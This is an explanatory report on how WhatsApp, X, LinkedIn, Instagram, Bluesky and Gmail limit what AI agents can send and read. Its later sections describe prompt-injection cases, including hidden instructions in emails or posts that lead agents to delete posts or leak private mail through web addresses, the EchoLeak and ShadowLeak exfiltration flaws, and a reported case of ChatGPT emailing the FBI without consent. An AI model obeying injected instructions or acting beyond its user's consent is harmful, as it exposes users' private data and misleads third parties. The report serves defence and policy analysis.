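A new business can reach far fewer people than someone with a free Gmail account, but an established one can reach many more than an Outlook mailbox allows. Meta's criteria set no minimum time at each level, but they require a business to use at least half its limit before it gets a higher one. A company that wants a higher limit for a future campaign therefore has a reason to send more messages now.

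A separate limit restricts a business to sending any one customer a message every six seconds on average, or up to 45 in a quick burst followed by a wait. That is still 600 messages an hour, so an agent stuck in a loop could make someone's phone unusable for a while.

### When recipients block the business

For example, a gym with a messaging limit of 10,000 recipients might tell its agent to send a new promotional template to 5,000 former members, many of whom never agreed to receive its messages. Meta would have two chances to react.

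The first comes while the messages are still going out. Meta's *Template pacing* explains that Meta may deliver a new marketing template to an undisclosed number of people, then hold the remaining messages while it waits for feedback. If the feedback is bad, Meta pauses the template and drops the held messages, so most of the 5,000 people might never receive the promotion.

But Meta doesn't hold the messages for long, because it wants even delayed campaigns to arrive within about an hour. If it hasn't received enough feedback by its deadline, it releases the held messages. A promotion sent at 3 a.m. might therefore get through because most recipients were asleep and hadn't blocked the gym yet.

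If the promotion gets through, Meta can still react to later complaints. It rates each template green, yellow or red based on negative feedback and how many people read the message, according to Meta's *Template quality rating*. The first time a template falls to the lowest rating, Meta pauses it for three hours. Meta pauses it for six hours the second time and disables it the third time, according to Meta's *Template pausing*. The gym can still send its other templates from the same number.

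The phone number has its own rating. *Understanding phone number quality rating in WhatsApp*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, says this rating reflects the last seven days, gives more weight to recent messages, and takes account of blocks, reports and the reasons people give for blocking. If the gym keeps sending unwelcome promotions, Meta can reduce how many messages the gym may send or remove its access.

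The gym can also edit a disabled template and submit it again. If Meta paused the template while holding messages back, the pause lasts until someone lifts it. It can be lifted through the API, so software with the right access could do this without consulting anyone at the gym.

These ratings work reasonably well against spam because recipients know when they don't want a message. They are much less useful against errors, because a customer who gets a friendly reply with the wrong price has no reason to block the shop and may not discover the mistake until they pay.

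### The ban on AI providers

Meta excludes some kinds of organisation from the API, including political parties and law enforcement agencies. In October 2025, it announced that it would also exclude providers of AI assistants from 15 January 2026.

PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* quotes the clause, which bars providers of large language models, general-purpose assistants and similar technologies from using the API to offer these technologies when they are the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary)" function. A hotel can therefore use a language model, even the one behind ChatGPT, to answer questions about its rooms, but OpenAI can't offer ChatGPT as a WhatsApp contact. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app.

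Meta said it excluded AI providers because it had built the API for companies to talk to their customers, not to distribute standalone assistants, according to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*.

The ban did little to protect people from unwanted messages. Someone who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp wrote to it as they would to any other business. The assistant couldn't use the API to read that person's other chats or send messages in their name, and it was subject to the 24-hour window, like the furniture shop's agent. Its access was fairly limited compared with that of an assistant that can read and send from someone's whole mailbox.

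### The competition cases in Italy, the EU and Brazil

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. After Meta changed its terms, the authority widened the case and imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation (Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*).

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own investigation in December 2025. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that interim measures might be necessary (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta responded in March by letting rival assistants back in for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban, according to *A rare show of force* by the law firm Houthoff.

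On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (EUbusiness, *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals says EU*). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029. Meta said it would appeal, and faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it doesn't comply (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission published its full decision on 20 October, with the main investigation still open. It has not made a final finding that Meta broke the law.

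Brazil's competition authority, Cade, also brought a case. Meta has admitted AI providers there since March, but it still charges them.

Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* lists every market where Meta accepts that the law requires it to admit these assistants. This was the position in late 2026:

| Users' phone numbers | AI providers admitted under Meta's policy from | Charge for each reply |
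|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16 February 2026 | None since 13 May |
| The other 26 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway | 11 March 2026 | None since 13 May |
| Brazil | 11 March 2026 | Yes |
| Türkiye | 15 October 2026 | None |
| All other countries | Not admitted | – |

Meta says its European charges ended on 13 May, almost four weeks before the Commission's order. Either the company stopped charging before it had to, or it later backdated the change.

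Access depends on the country code of the user's phone number, so an assistant can answer someone with an Irish number but must turn away someone with a British one.

### Meta's arguments and its rivals'

Meta argued that AI companies didn't need WhatsApp to reach users, that technical pressure on its systems justified the ban, and that the fee had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

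Long conversations with a chatbot might put more load on Meta's systems than delivery reminders do, but Meta could handle that with a rate limit or a fee that reflected its costs, without banning a whole type of company. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said competitors could not sustain the fee Meta chose, although Chan notes that Ribera gave no details.

Meta also objected that the order would let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, which it called "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay." This argument was weak for replies in June because, according to Meta, no business had paid for ordinary replies since November 2024. The exception was AI providers, which Meta had charged in Europe between February and May.

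The argument has become stronger since 1 October, when Meta started charging businesses for replies beyond the first 1,000 a month from each phone number (Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform*). The Lisbon shop now pays for each reply beyond that limit, while an AI provider answering customers in the same city pays nothing.

The complainants' case is about users' choice of assistant and how quickly the Commission acts. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Ribera names ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke as assistants that people could use on WhatsApp before January. Without them, Meta AI would be the only general-purpose assistant left, and a small rival could go out of business before the Commission finished its investigation. Interaction, the start-up behind Poke, told The Irish Times that it was "very happy" with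 the order (*EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents*, 2026).

Meta has a second commercial interest here because it sells businesses its own AI agent. It estimates that, including delivery, a reply to a customer in Brazil costs a business 4 to 5 cents from this agent, 9 to 10 cents from an advanced rival model, and 2 to 3 cents from a simpler rival model. Meta does let businesses use these rivals for customer service, and charges the same to deliver their replies as to deliver a human employee's.

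The ban and the order against it affect which companies may offer an assistant, but not what a permitted assistant can do. The opt-in, template and 24-hour window rules apply in either case, and people still cannot give any assistant official access to their own chats.

### Personal accounts have no official API

Someone who wants an agent to read their family group and reply to friends has to connect it unofficially. WhatsApp lets people link a computer to their account by scanning a code with their phone. An agent can use software that imitates a linked computer, or operate WhatsApp's website in a browser where the user has logged in.

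Either way, there is no consent screen, and the agent can generally read the chats available to the linked device and message anyone the user could. The business limits on templates, opt-in and the 24-hour window do not apply to it. An unofficial agent on the shop owner's personal account can therefore send free text to a stranger, which the official API prevents the shop's agent from doing. The owner can disconnect the unofficial agent by removing the linked device.

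A sole trader who already uses the WhatsApp Business app has a safer option, which is to have a provider connect their number and existing chat history to the official API. This works only for business accounts, and the API's limits on templates and the 24-hour window apply.

For everyone else, the remaining limits are WhatsApp's terms of service, which forbid unauthorised automation, and the threat of a ban. There is little public evidence of how often Meta bans people for running a personal agent. According to its business policy, Meta uses automated checks and human review to examine account, group and profile information and reported messages. The policy doesn't mention routinely reading private messages, which WhatsApp encrypts. If Meta checks personal accounts in a similar way, an agent that messages hundreds of strangers is likely to attract attention, but one that answers a few friends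 at a normal pace could easily go unnoticed.

A ban can also affect the wrong person. The user loses the account they use to talk to family and friends, even if a bug in the software caused the messages, while the developer of a free, unofficial connection may lose nothing.

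## X, LinkedIn, Instagram and Bluesky: permission to publish

An agent's mistaken post on a social platform can reach all of an account's followers, who may copy it before the owner deletes it. X, LinkedIn, Instagram and Bluesky all let an app publish for a user, but their restrictions differ. On X, an app that can post can also read. LinkedIn lets almost any developer post for a member but lets very few read that member's posts. Instagram allows only professional accounts to publish through its API. Bluesky has a permission that allows only creating posts.

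These are the answers to the five opening questions for an ordinary developer in late 2026:

| Question | X | LinkedIn | Instagram | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an app read without posting? | Yes | Profile and email only | Yes | Yes |
| Can it draft without permission to post? | No | No | No | Not with the permission for posts |
| Can it post without reading? | No | Yes | No | Yes, but anyone can read public posts |
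| Does the platform limit whom it can reach? | For replies | No | Not for posts | No |
| Can readers tell it from a human? | If the account carries a label | Not reliably | Not reliably | If the account discloses it |

### X: posting comes with reading

Suppose a bookshop wants an agent to announce author events on its X account. The agent needs the `tweet.write` scope, but X also requires `tweet.read` and `users.read` for any app that posts. According to X's *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Code Flow with PKCE*, `tweet.read` covers every post the user can view, including posts from protected accounts, which only approved followers can see. An agent that only needs to publish can therefore also read the protected posts of any customers who have approved the shop as a follower.

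Direct messages have their own scopes, so the shop can deny the agent access to them. But X's *Integration Guide* lists `dm.read` as a requirement for `dm.write`, so an agent that tells customers their orders are ready can also read the shop's other conversations.

An app that only reads can leave out the writing scopes, and X then rejects its attempts to post. X has no scope for drafts. Deleting a post requires the same three scopes as creating one, and `tweet.write` also covers reposting. An agent that can post event announcements can therefore also delete old ones. According to X, the limit is 50 deletion requests every 15 minutes.

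Access tokens on X last two hours by default. To keep working for longer, an app must request another scope, `offline.access`, which gives it a refresh token. A developer whose agent works only while the user is present can omit this scope. The user then has to log in again for the next session, but the agent can't post overnight.

### What a post costs

X charges for each API request that writes something and for each item an app reads. Xpoz (2026), which sells social-media data, checked X's price list on 4 October and found the prices unchanged since August. X lists these among them:

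| Action | Price |
|---|---|
| Publish a post | $0.015 |
| Publish a post with a link | $0.20 |
| Publish a "summoned" post | $0.01 |
| Send a direct message | $0.015 |
| Read a post | $0.005 |
| Read one's own posts or mentions through one's own app | $0.001 |
| Read a direct message | $0.01 |

The bookshop would pay $6 a month to post thirty event announcements, each with a link to a booking page. Someone advertising a fake investment in 10,000 posts would pay $2,000 if each contained a link, or $150 if the link were only in the account's profile. These prices make bulk advertising more expensive, but a single false post without a link costs 1.5 cents.

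Developers can also set a maximum amount to spend in each billing period, after which X blocks their requests. With a limit of $5, an agent could publish at most 333 posts without links or 25 with them, and fewer if it also read anything. This is a useful safeguard because X enforces it even when the agent malfunctions. However, the limit applies to the developer's account. The bookshop can set the limit if it registers its own app, but if it uses a vendor's assistant, the vendor sets one limit for all its customers.

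The rate limits for creating posts on X are harder to establish. Czuryszkiewicz (2026), writing for a company that sells a posting service, found three different limits in X's documentation on the same day. X's rate-limit page lists 100 posts per user every 15 minutes and 10,000 per app in 24 hours, and another vendor, PostEverywhere, uses these figures. X's guide to managing posts lists 200 requests per 15 minutes, as well as a limit of 300 in three hours, including reposts.

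If X enforces the three-hour limit, one account can publish 2,400 posts a day, which would cost $36 without links or $480 with them. At 100 posts every 15 minutes, the account could publish 9,600 a day, for $144 without links or $1,920 with them. Under any of these limits, an agent could publish dozens of wrong announcements before the shop's owner next checked the account.

### Replies only by invitation

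On 23 February 2026, X stopped most apps from posting unsolicited replies. PiunikaWeb's *x api blocks automated spam replies* (2026) describes the problem as bots that posted repetitive replies and cryptocurrency spam within seconds of a popular post. X now rejects a reply from these apps unless the author of the original post mentions the replying account or quotes one of its posts. People who type replies in X itself are unaffected.

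This is one of the few cases where a platform's server checks whom an agent is writing to. The agent can answer a customer who asks the bookshop's account when an event starts, but if an instruction planted in a web page leads it to try to reply to a politician's post, X rejects the reply, even though the agent's token includes `tweet.write`.

An attacker can still enable the agent to reply by mentioning the bookshop's account. WhatsApp's 24-hour window has the same weakness, but on X the replies are public. A hidden instruction in the attacker's post could make the agent publish something embarrassing under the shop's name.

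The check also applies whether an agent replies on its own or shows each reply to a person first. If the shop's owner approves a friendly reply to a local author who hasn't mentioned the shop, X still rejects it when it comes through the API. The owner has to copy the text into X and post it herself.

X's *Create or Edit Post* states that apps also need an Enterprise plan, X's contract for large customers, to quote other people's posts. This prevents an agent without that plan from quoting a stranger's post when it can't reply to it. But X doesn't list a similar technical block on new posts that mention someone. Its rules forbid unsolicited mentions, so an agent that makes them may lose its access, but the first ones may get through.

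Enterprise customers are exempt from the reply check. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) reports that X intends the pay-per-use plan for hobbyists, prototypes and apps with few users, and still requires an Enterprise plan for commercial use. The check therefore applies to small developers but not to the companies with the most users. X's automation rules still require Enterprise customers to have the recipient's agreement, but X has to enforce this by other means.

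### Consent to automated actions

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, state that connecting an app through OAuth is not "by itself" enough consent for automated actions. The developer must describe the types of action, get the user's express consent to them and stop when the user asks. If the app's purpose changes substantially, the developer must ask for consent again.

These are good rules for AI agents, which often gain abilities after people connect them. But X doesn't describe a confirmation step like Google's, and it can't tell from a request whether the developer explained anything to the user.

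Several other rules go further than the permissions do:

- **Direct messages.** A developer may send automated messages only to people who have indicated that they want them. Following the account isn't enough. The API itself can start a conversation with a stranger, unless the recipient's settings prevent it.
- **Likes.** X has a scope for liking posts, `like.write`, but a person has to initiate each like. An agent that likes everything its user's friends post would break the rule with a valid token.
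- **AI replies.** Anyone who runs an AI reply bot needs X's written approval beforehand. The bookshop's agent needs it even to answer people who mention the shop.

X doesn't describe any technical check for the last of these. An unapproved agent that replies only when someone mentions it sends the same request as an approved one. A dishonest developer can therefore skip the wait for approval that honest developers face and start posting, hoping that X doesn't notice.

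### The automated-account label

X's *Developer Guidelines* require an automated account to carry an "Automated" label, state in its profile who runs it, and link to an account that a human manages. According to X's *About automated account labels*, the label appears on the profile and may also appear on posts. The person who manages the account turns the label on. X also records in each post's metadata the name and web address of the app that created the post, so X can identify the app even if the account has no label.

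The label works well for an account that posts only earthquake warnings. It fits personal assistants badly because it describes a whole account, and X tells readers that an account with the label "is not human-run". If the bookshop's owner writes most of her posts herself and an agent adds one on Fridays, the label would be inaccurate for the posts she writes. Without the label, readers would probably assume that she wrote the Friday posts too. A label on each post would solve this, and X already has the information it needs to label posts that come through the API.

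### LinkedIn: open for posting, closed for reading

LinkedIn separates posting from reading more sharply than X does. LinkedIn's *getting access* lists the permissions any developer can add to an app without approval. Some let the app see a member's name, headline, photo and email address. Another, `w_member_social`, lets it post, comment and like on behalf of a member who has agreed.

LinkedIn grants the permission to read a member's posts, `r_member_social`, only to developers it has specifically approved. Even then, according to a 2024 version of LinkedIn's *Social Access Control*, an app can retrieve a personal post only for the member who wrote it. LinkedIn's *increasing access* shows that developers approved for the Advertising API get permission to read and write a company page's posts, but only permission to write posts for an individual member.

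The bookshop's owner could therefore connect an agent that LinkedIn has not reviewed and let it publish to her professional contacts. To post from the shop's company page, the agent would need `w_organization_social`, which requires approval. The owner would also need a suitable role on the page, according to LinkedIn.

Like Google with Gmail, LinkedIn restricts reading more than writing, but it goes further by closing the reading permission to most developers. An agent that can't read comments can't follow an instruction hidden in one, and it can't copy the owner's private messages, because the open permissions don't cover those either. But it also won't see a comment saying that the event has the wrong date, and it can't check whether it has already posted the announcement unless it keeps its own records.

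The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let users take their data elsewhere, and LinkedIn provides an API through which members in the European Economic Area can let an app read their own data. An agent may therefore be able to read the LinkedIn posts of a user in Dublin but not those of a user in Leeds.

### What LinkedIn's user agreement forbids

LinkedIn's user agreement forbids members to use bots or other unauthorised automated methods to access the service, send messages, or create, comment on, like or share posts. How this applies to agents depends largely on what counts as "unauthorised". LinkedIn created the `w_member_social` permission to let apps publish, so an app can clearly use it to post an announcement the account owner has approved. It is less clear whether an agent may use the same permission to comment on 50 strangers' posts a day without asking the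 owner. The token allows commenting, but LinkedIn could reasonably treat the comments as artificial engagement that its agreement is meant to prevent.

The agreement binds the member, so LinkedIn can restrict the member's account as well as the developer's app. The agreement also covers browser extensions and other tools that work through the website.

PostEverywhere found no published limit on how much an agent can post to LinkedIn, so a developer may discover the limit only when LinkedIn starts refusing requests.

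### Instagram: professional accounts only

Instagram's API is for professional accounts, which include business and creator accounts. Meta shut down its API for personal accounts in December 2024. Anyone can switch to a professional account for free, but professional accounts have to be public. Someone with a private account can't use the official API without first making the account visible to everyone.

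An app that publishes to Instagram needs two permissions, according to *Social Media Platform API Rules in 2026*, a guide on a software vendor's website. `instagram_business_basic` lets it read the account's profile and posts, and `instagram_business_content_publish` lets it publish. An analytics tool can request the first alone, but an app that publishes can also read, as on X. Private messages and comments have separate permissions, so the bookshop can leave them out.

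To publish on Instagram, an app first creates what Meta calls a container, which holds the picture and caption, and then sends a second request to publish it. An AI agent could show the account owner the post and wait for her answer between the two requests. However, the same permission covers both, so only the developer's code makes the agent wait. The container also doesn't appear as an editable draft in the owner's Instagram app.

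An account can publish 100 posts through the API in any 24 hours. This is far below X's limits, but few businesses would need more. According to the vendor's guide, each account is also limited to 200 API requests an hour. At two requests per post, an agent could publish all 100 posts in about an hour. The cap would then block further posts through the API until the next day, but a shop that normally posts three times a week would already have about eight months' worth of posts online.

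Meta reviews an app before it can publish to other people's accounts. Developers have to record a video showing how they use each permission, and they typically wait at least five working days, according to the same guide. If Meta rejects the request, the developer has to submit it again. Developers who publish only to accounts they own or manage can skip this review, so an agent that the bookshop builds for itself probably wouldn't need it.

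### Bluesky: app passwords and narrower permissions

Bluesky runs on an open system called the AT Protocol. Each user has a store of records on a server, and each post, like or follow is a record of a particular type. Bluesky runs the servers for most users, but people can also run their own.

For a long time, users usually connected an app to Bluesky with an app password. The user creates one in Bluesky's settings, gives it to the app, and can cancel it without affecting other app passwords. The app can then do most of what the user can, including post, delete posts, follow, like and edit the profile. The main exception is private messages, which the app can reach only if the user ticks a box when creating the password. The app also can't delete the account or create more app passwords.

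Bluesky has since added OAuth. Its first scopes were temporary, and the main one, `transition:generic`, gave about as much access as an app password. Newer permissions can name a type of record and an action. For example, `repo:app.bsky.feed.post?action=create` lets an app create posts in the user's store (`repo`) and nothing else.

The server that holds the account enforces this permission. Bluesky runs that server for most users, but anyone who hosts their own account has to keep the server's software up to date.

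### An agent that can create posts but not delete them

The bookshop could set up its agent on Bluesky like this:

1. The developer publishes a short file that describes the app. The file's web address serves as the app's client ID. Nobody at Bluesky has to approve it.
2. The app requests the basic `atproto` scope, which identifies the account, and the permission to create posts. To include pictures, it also requests permission to upload images.
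3. The shop's owner logs in on her account's server and agrees.
4. The agent submits an announcement. The server checks that the record is a post and the action is `create`, and publishes it.
5. A publisher's press release contains a hidden instruction to delete the shop's old posts and copy its private messages. The agent tries to do both, and the server refuses both requests.

The agent in the fifth step could have deleted the posts if it had used an app password. The narrower permission also prevents it from following people, liking posts or changing the shop's profile, because those actions involve other types of record.

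None of the other three platforms' permissions matches this. On X, the shop can keep the agent out of private messages but can't stop it from deleting posts. LinkedIn's open permission also lets the agent comment and like, and Instagram's publishing permission comes with access to read the account.

The Bluesky agent can still do harm. A reply is also a post record, so the agent can reply to any public post whose author hasn't restricted replies, and it can mention anyone in the reply. It can also announce an event on the wrong date, and the owner would have to delete the announcement because the agent can't. To correct its own mistakes, the agent would need permission to delete any of the shop's posts.

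If the developer leaves `?action=create` out of the permission, the app can change and delete posts as well as create them. An owner who clicks through the consent screen quickly may not notice the broader permission.

On Bluesky, too, an agent without permission to read can still find a stranger's post and follow an instruction in it, because anyone can read public posts without logging in. The agent's permissions protect only the private parts of the account.

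In 2025, Bluesky let an account create up to about 1,666 records an hour and 11,666 a day. It also asked developers to limit their bots' replies, likes and reposts to users who had tagged the bot. X has a similar rule on replies, but its server rejects replies that break the rule, while Bluesky has relied on removing accounts that spam people.

Older tools and simple bots often still use app passwords because the passwords take a minute to set up. The new permissions don't help a user whose agent asks for an app password, and the user can't later restrict what that password allows.

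### What each platform reviews, before and after

| Platform | Before an app can publish | After it has access |
|---|---|---|
| X | The developer describes the use; AI reply bots need written approval | X can audit a developer once a year, and can suspend apps and accounts |
| LinkedIn | Nothing for a member's own posts; approval for company pages | LinkedIn can restrict the app or the member |
| Instagram | Meta checks how the app uses each permission | Developers certify their use of data each year |
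| Bluesky | Nothing | Bluesky moderates posts and accounts |

Meta's review is the most thorough of the four for ordinary publishing, covering the app's purpose and how it uses data. But like Google's review, it relies on a video, which can't show what an assistant will write after its developer switches to another language model. X's approval for AI replies is closer to what an agent needs because it concerns what the software does to other people, though it covers only replies.

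X can quickly withdraw access it has given an app. According to ForkLog, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced on 15 January 2026 that the company had revoked API access for apps that paid people to post. He blamed those apps for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". Because each app has its own credentials, X could cut off a whole service without suspending every user who had connected to it.

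These apps probably relied on reading at least as much as on posting, since they had to see people's posts to decide whom to pay. Bier expected the spam to fall once the bots' operators realised that nobody was paying them. If he was right, revoking an app's read access can sometimes reduce what other accounts publish. Separate read and post permissions for each app don't account for this effect.

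Checks made after an app is approved are less effective against agents' mistakes than against spam. X can suspend a spammer after a thousand posts and still protect most of its users. But if an agent publishes one defamatory claim about a local author, suspending the app the next morning won't undo the damage.

### How much automated posting uses the official APIs

None of the four platforms appears to publish the share of automated posts that arrive through its official API, so it is hard to know how much these permissions and prices affect automated posting overall. X's restriction on replies should have removed much of the spam if most bots use the API, but if most already post through browsers or imitation apps, it mainly affected developers who were following the rules.

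Older studies of bots don't settle this. Pew Research Center estimated in 2018 that suspected bots had posted about two-thirds of the links to popular websites on Twitter, as X was then called. But Pew identified bots by how accounts behaved, not by how their posts reached the platform, and its estimate long predates current AI agents. Bier's statement about paid posting doesn't settle it either, because it contains no figures.

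X could measure at least part of this, because it records which app created each post made through the API. It could compare the number of suspected spam replies before and after 23 February, and check how many of the remaining ones came from apps. Outside researchers would find this harder, partly because X now charges half a cent to read each post, or $5,000 for a sample of one million.

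## What happened when AI assistants were connected to mailboxes

There is more public evidence about agents in mailboxes than about agents on social media. Security researchers have attacked assistants that read mail, and users have reported assistants that sent or deleted mail against their wishes. A read-only scope would have prevented some of this harm, but an assistant can leak private mail even if it has no permission to send mail.

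### How private mail can leak from a read-only assistant

An assistant that summarises Hana's email each morning needs only the `gmail.readonly` permission. If a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to forward her bank statements and the assistant tries to obey, Gmail won't send the email. But many assistants can also open web pages, which gives the attacker another way to get the data.

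OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address of whatever a visitor requests, and commonly records it. If an attacker can make the assistant request an address that contains private information, the attacker can read that information in the website's records. The request might only be for an image, so Hana may notice nothing. Gmail can't prevent this, because the assistant has only used Gmail to read a message, which its scope allows.

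In 2025, researchers found serious flaws in two widely used assistants that could have let attackers take data from users' mailboxes. EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot and put Outlook mail and data in other Microsoft services at risk, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a Gmail account, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*.

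Microsoft patched EchoLeak, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists as critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it. OpenAI learned of ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025 and had fixed it by early August. Radware, the security firm that discovered ShadowLeak, said it had seen no real attacks, but its researchers also said that a business using ChatGPT would find one nearly impossible to detect, so some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

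Microsoft has since disclosed another flaw that could expose information through Copilot (*CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*) and says it has fully mitigated the flaw.

### How Microsoft and OpenAI restrict outgoing data

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes defences that make an attack less likely from those that guarantee a particular attack will fail. Its software marks text from outside sources and tries to detect hidden instructions, but some of these instructions may still get through. Microsoft therefore also blocks known ways of sending data out, such as certain images and links, whether or not it has detected an attack.

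Before an agent opens a web address, OpenAI checks whether that exact address is in an index of public addresses, which it compiles without access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain Hana's private data. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or Hana sees a warning before the page opens.

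OpenAI decided against simply listing trusted websites, partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an untrusted one. It also worried that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would click through them without thinking. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the same protection applies to searches and page visits in Deep Research.

The check stops an agent from leaking data inside a web address, but OpenAI doesn't claim that it makes browsing safe in general. Data can also leak in less obvious ways. Microsoft points out that an attacker who can see whether an agent used a tool learns one piece of information from that alone.

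In June 2026, OpenAI began offering many ChatGPT users a setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits the requests ChatGPT can make to outside sites. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed it because the limits don't depend on an AI model's judgement. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode makes ChatGPT less useful and is meant for people at higher risk.

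### Willison's three conditions and Meta's Rule of Two

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has a simple test for whether an agent is at risk. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world

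The risk arises because a language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of text, and can't reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from those it should ignore. A mail tool can meet all three conditions for this risk by itself, because a mailbox holds private information, anyone can send email to it, and an agent with permission to send can forward what it finds.

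Willison lists more than a dozen AI products with this kind of flaw and says their makers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. But a user can recreate the problem by connecting a read-only mail tool and a separate web tool to the same agent. Each tool might be reasonably safe alone, but neither developer controls the combination. Willison also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways.

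Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar argument into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to check them.

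Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. An agent that can delete Hana's mail but not send any has Meta's property because it can change things, even though it might have no way to leak data.

Meta suggests three ways to make a mail assistant follow the rule. It could read mail only from trusted senders, it could have no access to private data, or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. On Gmail, a developer has to build these limits separately from the scopes. A list of trusted senders offers less protection if an attacker takes over a colleague's account, or if the colleague forwards a stranger's email.

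### Which permissions are safe for an assistant that summarises mail

Applied to Hana's assistant, the two arguments give these results:

| What the assistant can do | Could a hidden instruction make it leak private mail? |
|---|---|
| Read mail, with no web access and no outside images or links in its summaries | No, if it has no other tools that communicate externally |
| Read mail and open any web address | Yes |
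| Read mail and open only addresses that are already public | Yes, but with much more difficulty |
| Read mail and create drafts with `gmail.compose` | Yes, unless separate software blocks sending |
| Read mail and create drafts with Outlook's `Mail.ReadWrite` | Not by email, but it could delete or change messages |
| Read and send mail, with a person approving each message | Yes, if the person approves the wrong message |
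| Send mail without reading the mailbox | No, but it also can't summarise mail |

The first option is the safest for an assistant that only summarises, but Gmail enforces only part of it. The developer has to make sure that the assistant can't open web pages and that its window doesn't load images from addresses the model has written.

The `gmail.metadata` permission, which covers only labels and headers, would expose less private information, but an attacker could still put an instruction in the subject line. The assistant also couldn't summarise emails without access to their bodies.

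Even the safest option doesn't guarantee an accurate summary. A stranger's email could cause the model to include a fake new phone number for Hana's bank, and she might call it. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's response as a less serious consequence of prompt injection and doesn't claim that its rule prevents such misinformation.

### Claude's permission to send from Gmail

In December 2025, Anthropic's assistant Claude could search a connected Gmail account but couldn't create or change emails, according to Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*. In August 2026, Anthropic let Claude send emails. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reports that the feature launched for paying customers and required approval before sending by default. Some users were still worried, including one who wrote that "the hard part is the apology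 email it sends next".

Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* warns that Claude could invent a fact, misunderstand a request or follow an instruction hidden in an incoming email, and advises users to keep approval on. If an attacker got an assistant to send a phishing link, the recipient's normal defences might not help much. Microsoft notes that such a message passes standard checks for forged email because it comes from the user's own account.

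At the end of October, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* still stated that Claude asked before every send, reply and forward by default. By 27 November, Anthropic had added an exception for "Auto mode". In this mode, Claude can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

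This exception affects many people because Anthropic has changed the default. In a 22 October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. A Pro customer who never changes the settings may therefore not see an email before Claude sends it.

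Anthropic has a reasonable argument for the change. It says that in its tests of Claude Code, its programming tool, the automated check caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. But those tests covered commands, and dangerous emails can be harder to recognise. If Claude offers a customer last year's price, a check without access to the new price may not flag the email.

According to Anthropic's help page *Gmail*, Claude's tools can search, draft, send, reply to and forward email, move messages to the trash, and create filters. A single scope, `gmail.modify`, would allow all of these except creating filters. The page mentions that Google's consent screen includes permission to send, but doesn't name the scopes Claude requests.

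With `gmail.readonly` alone, Gmail would reject anything Claude tried to send, but the user would lose the new feature. No Gmail scope offers anything in between. Users can turn off individual tools in Claude, or set some of them to "Always ask", but these are Anthropic's controls and don't narrow the permission Google has granted. Google's own servers can now ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. It is unclear from Anthropic's help page whether a person always answers that request in Auto mode.

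### The claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI

In September 2026, screenshots shared on X showed a Reddit user accusing ChatGPT of emailing the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. According to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, the screenshots appeared to show ChatGPT saying that it had searched the account for FBI contacts, written a message and sent it. The newspaper couldn't verify the claim, and the original Reddit post was no longer available. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) also found no independent evidence that ChatGPT had sent the email.

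The apparent confession is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a convincing apology for something that never happened, especially if the user has just accused it. The message in the account's Sent folder, or a record of the request from Google or OpenAI, would be much better evidence.

Some people were wrong to dismiss the story on the grounds that ChatGPT could only chat, since TechRadar has published a writer's account of sending an email through ChatGPT.

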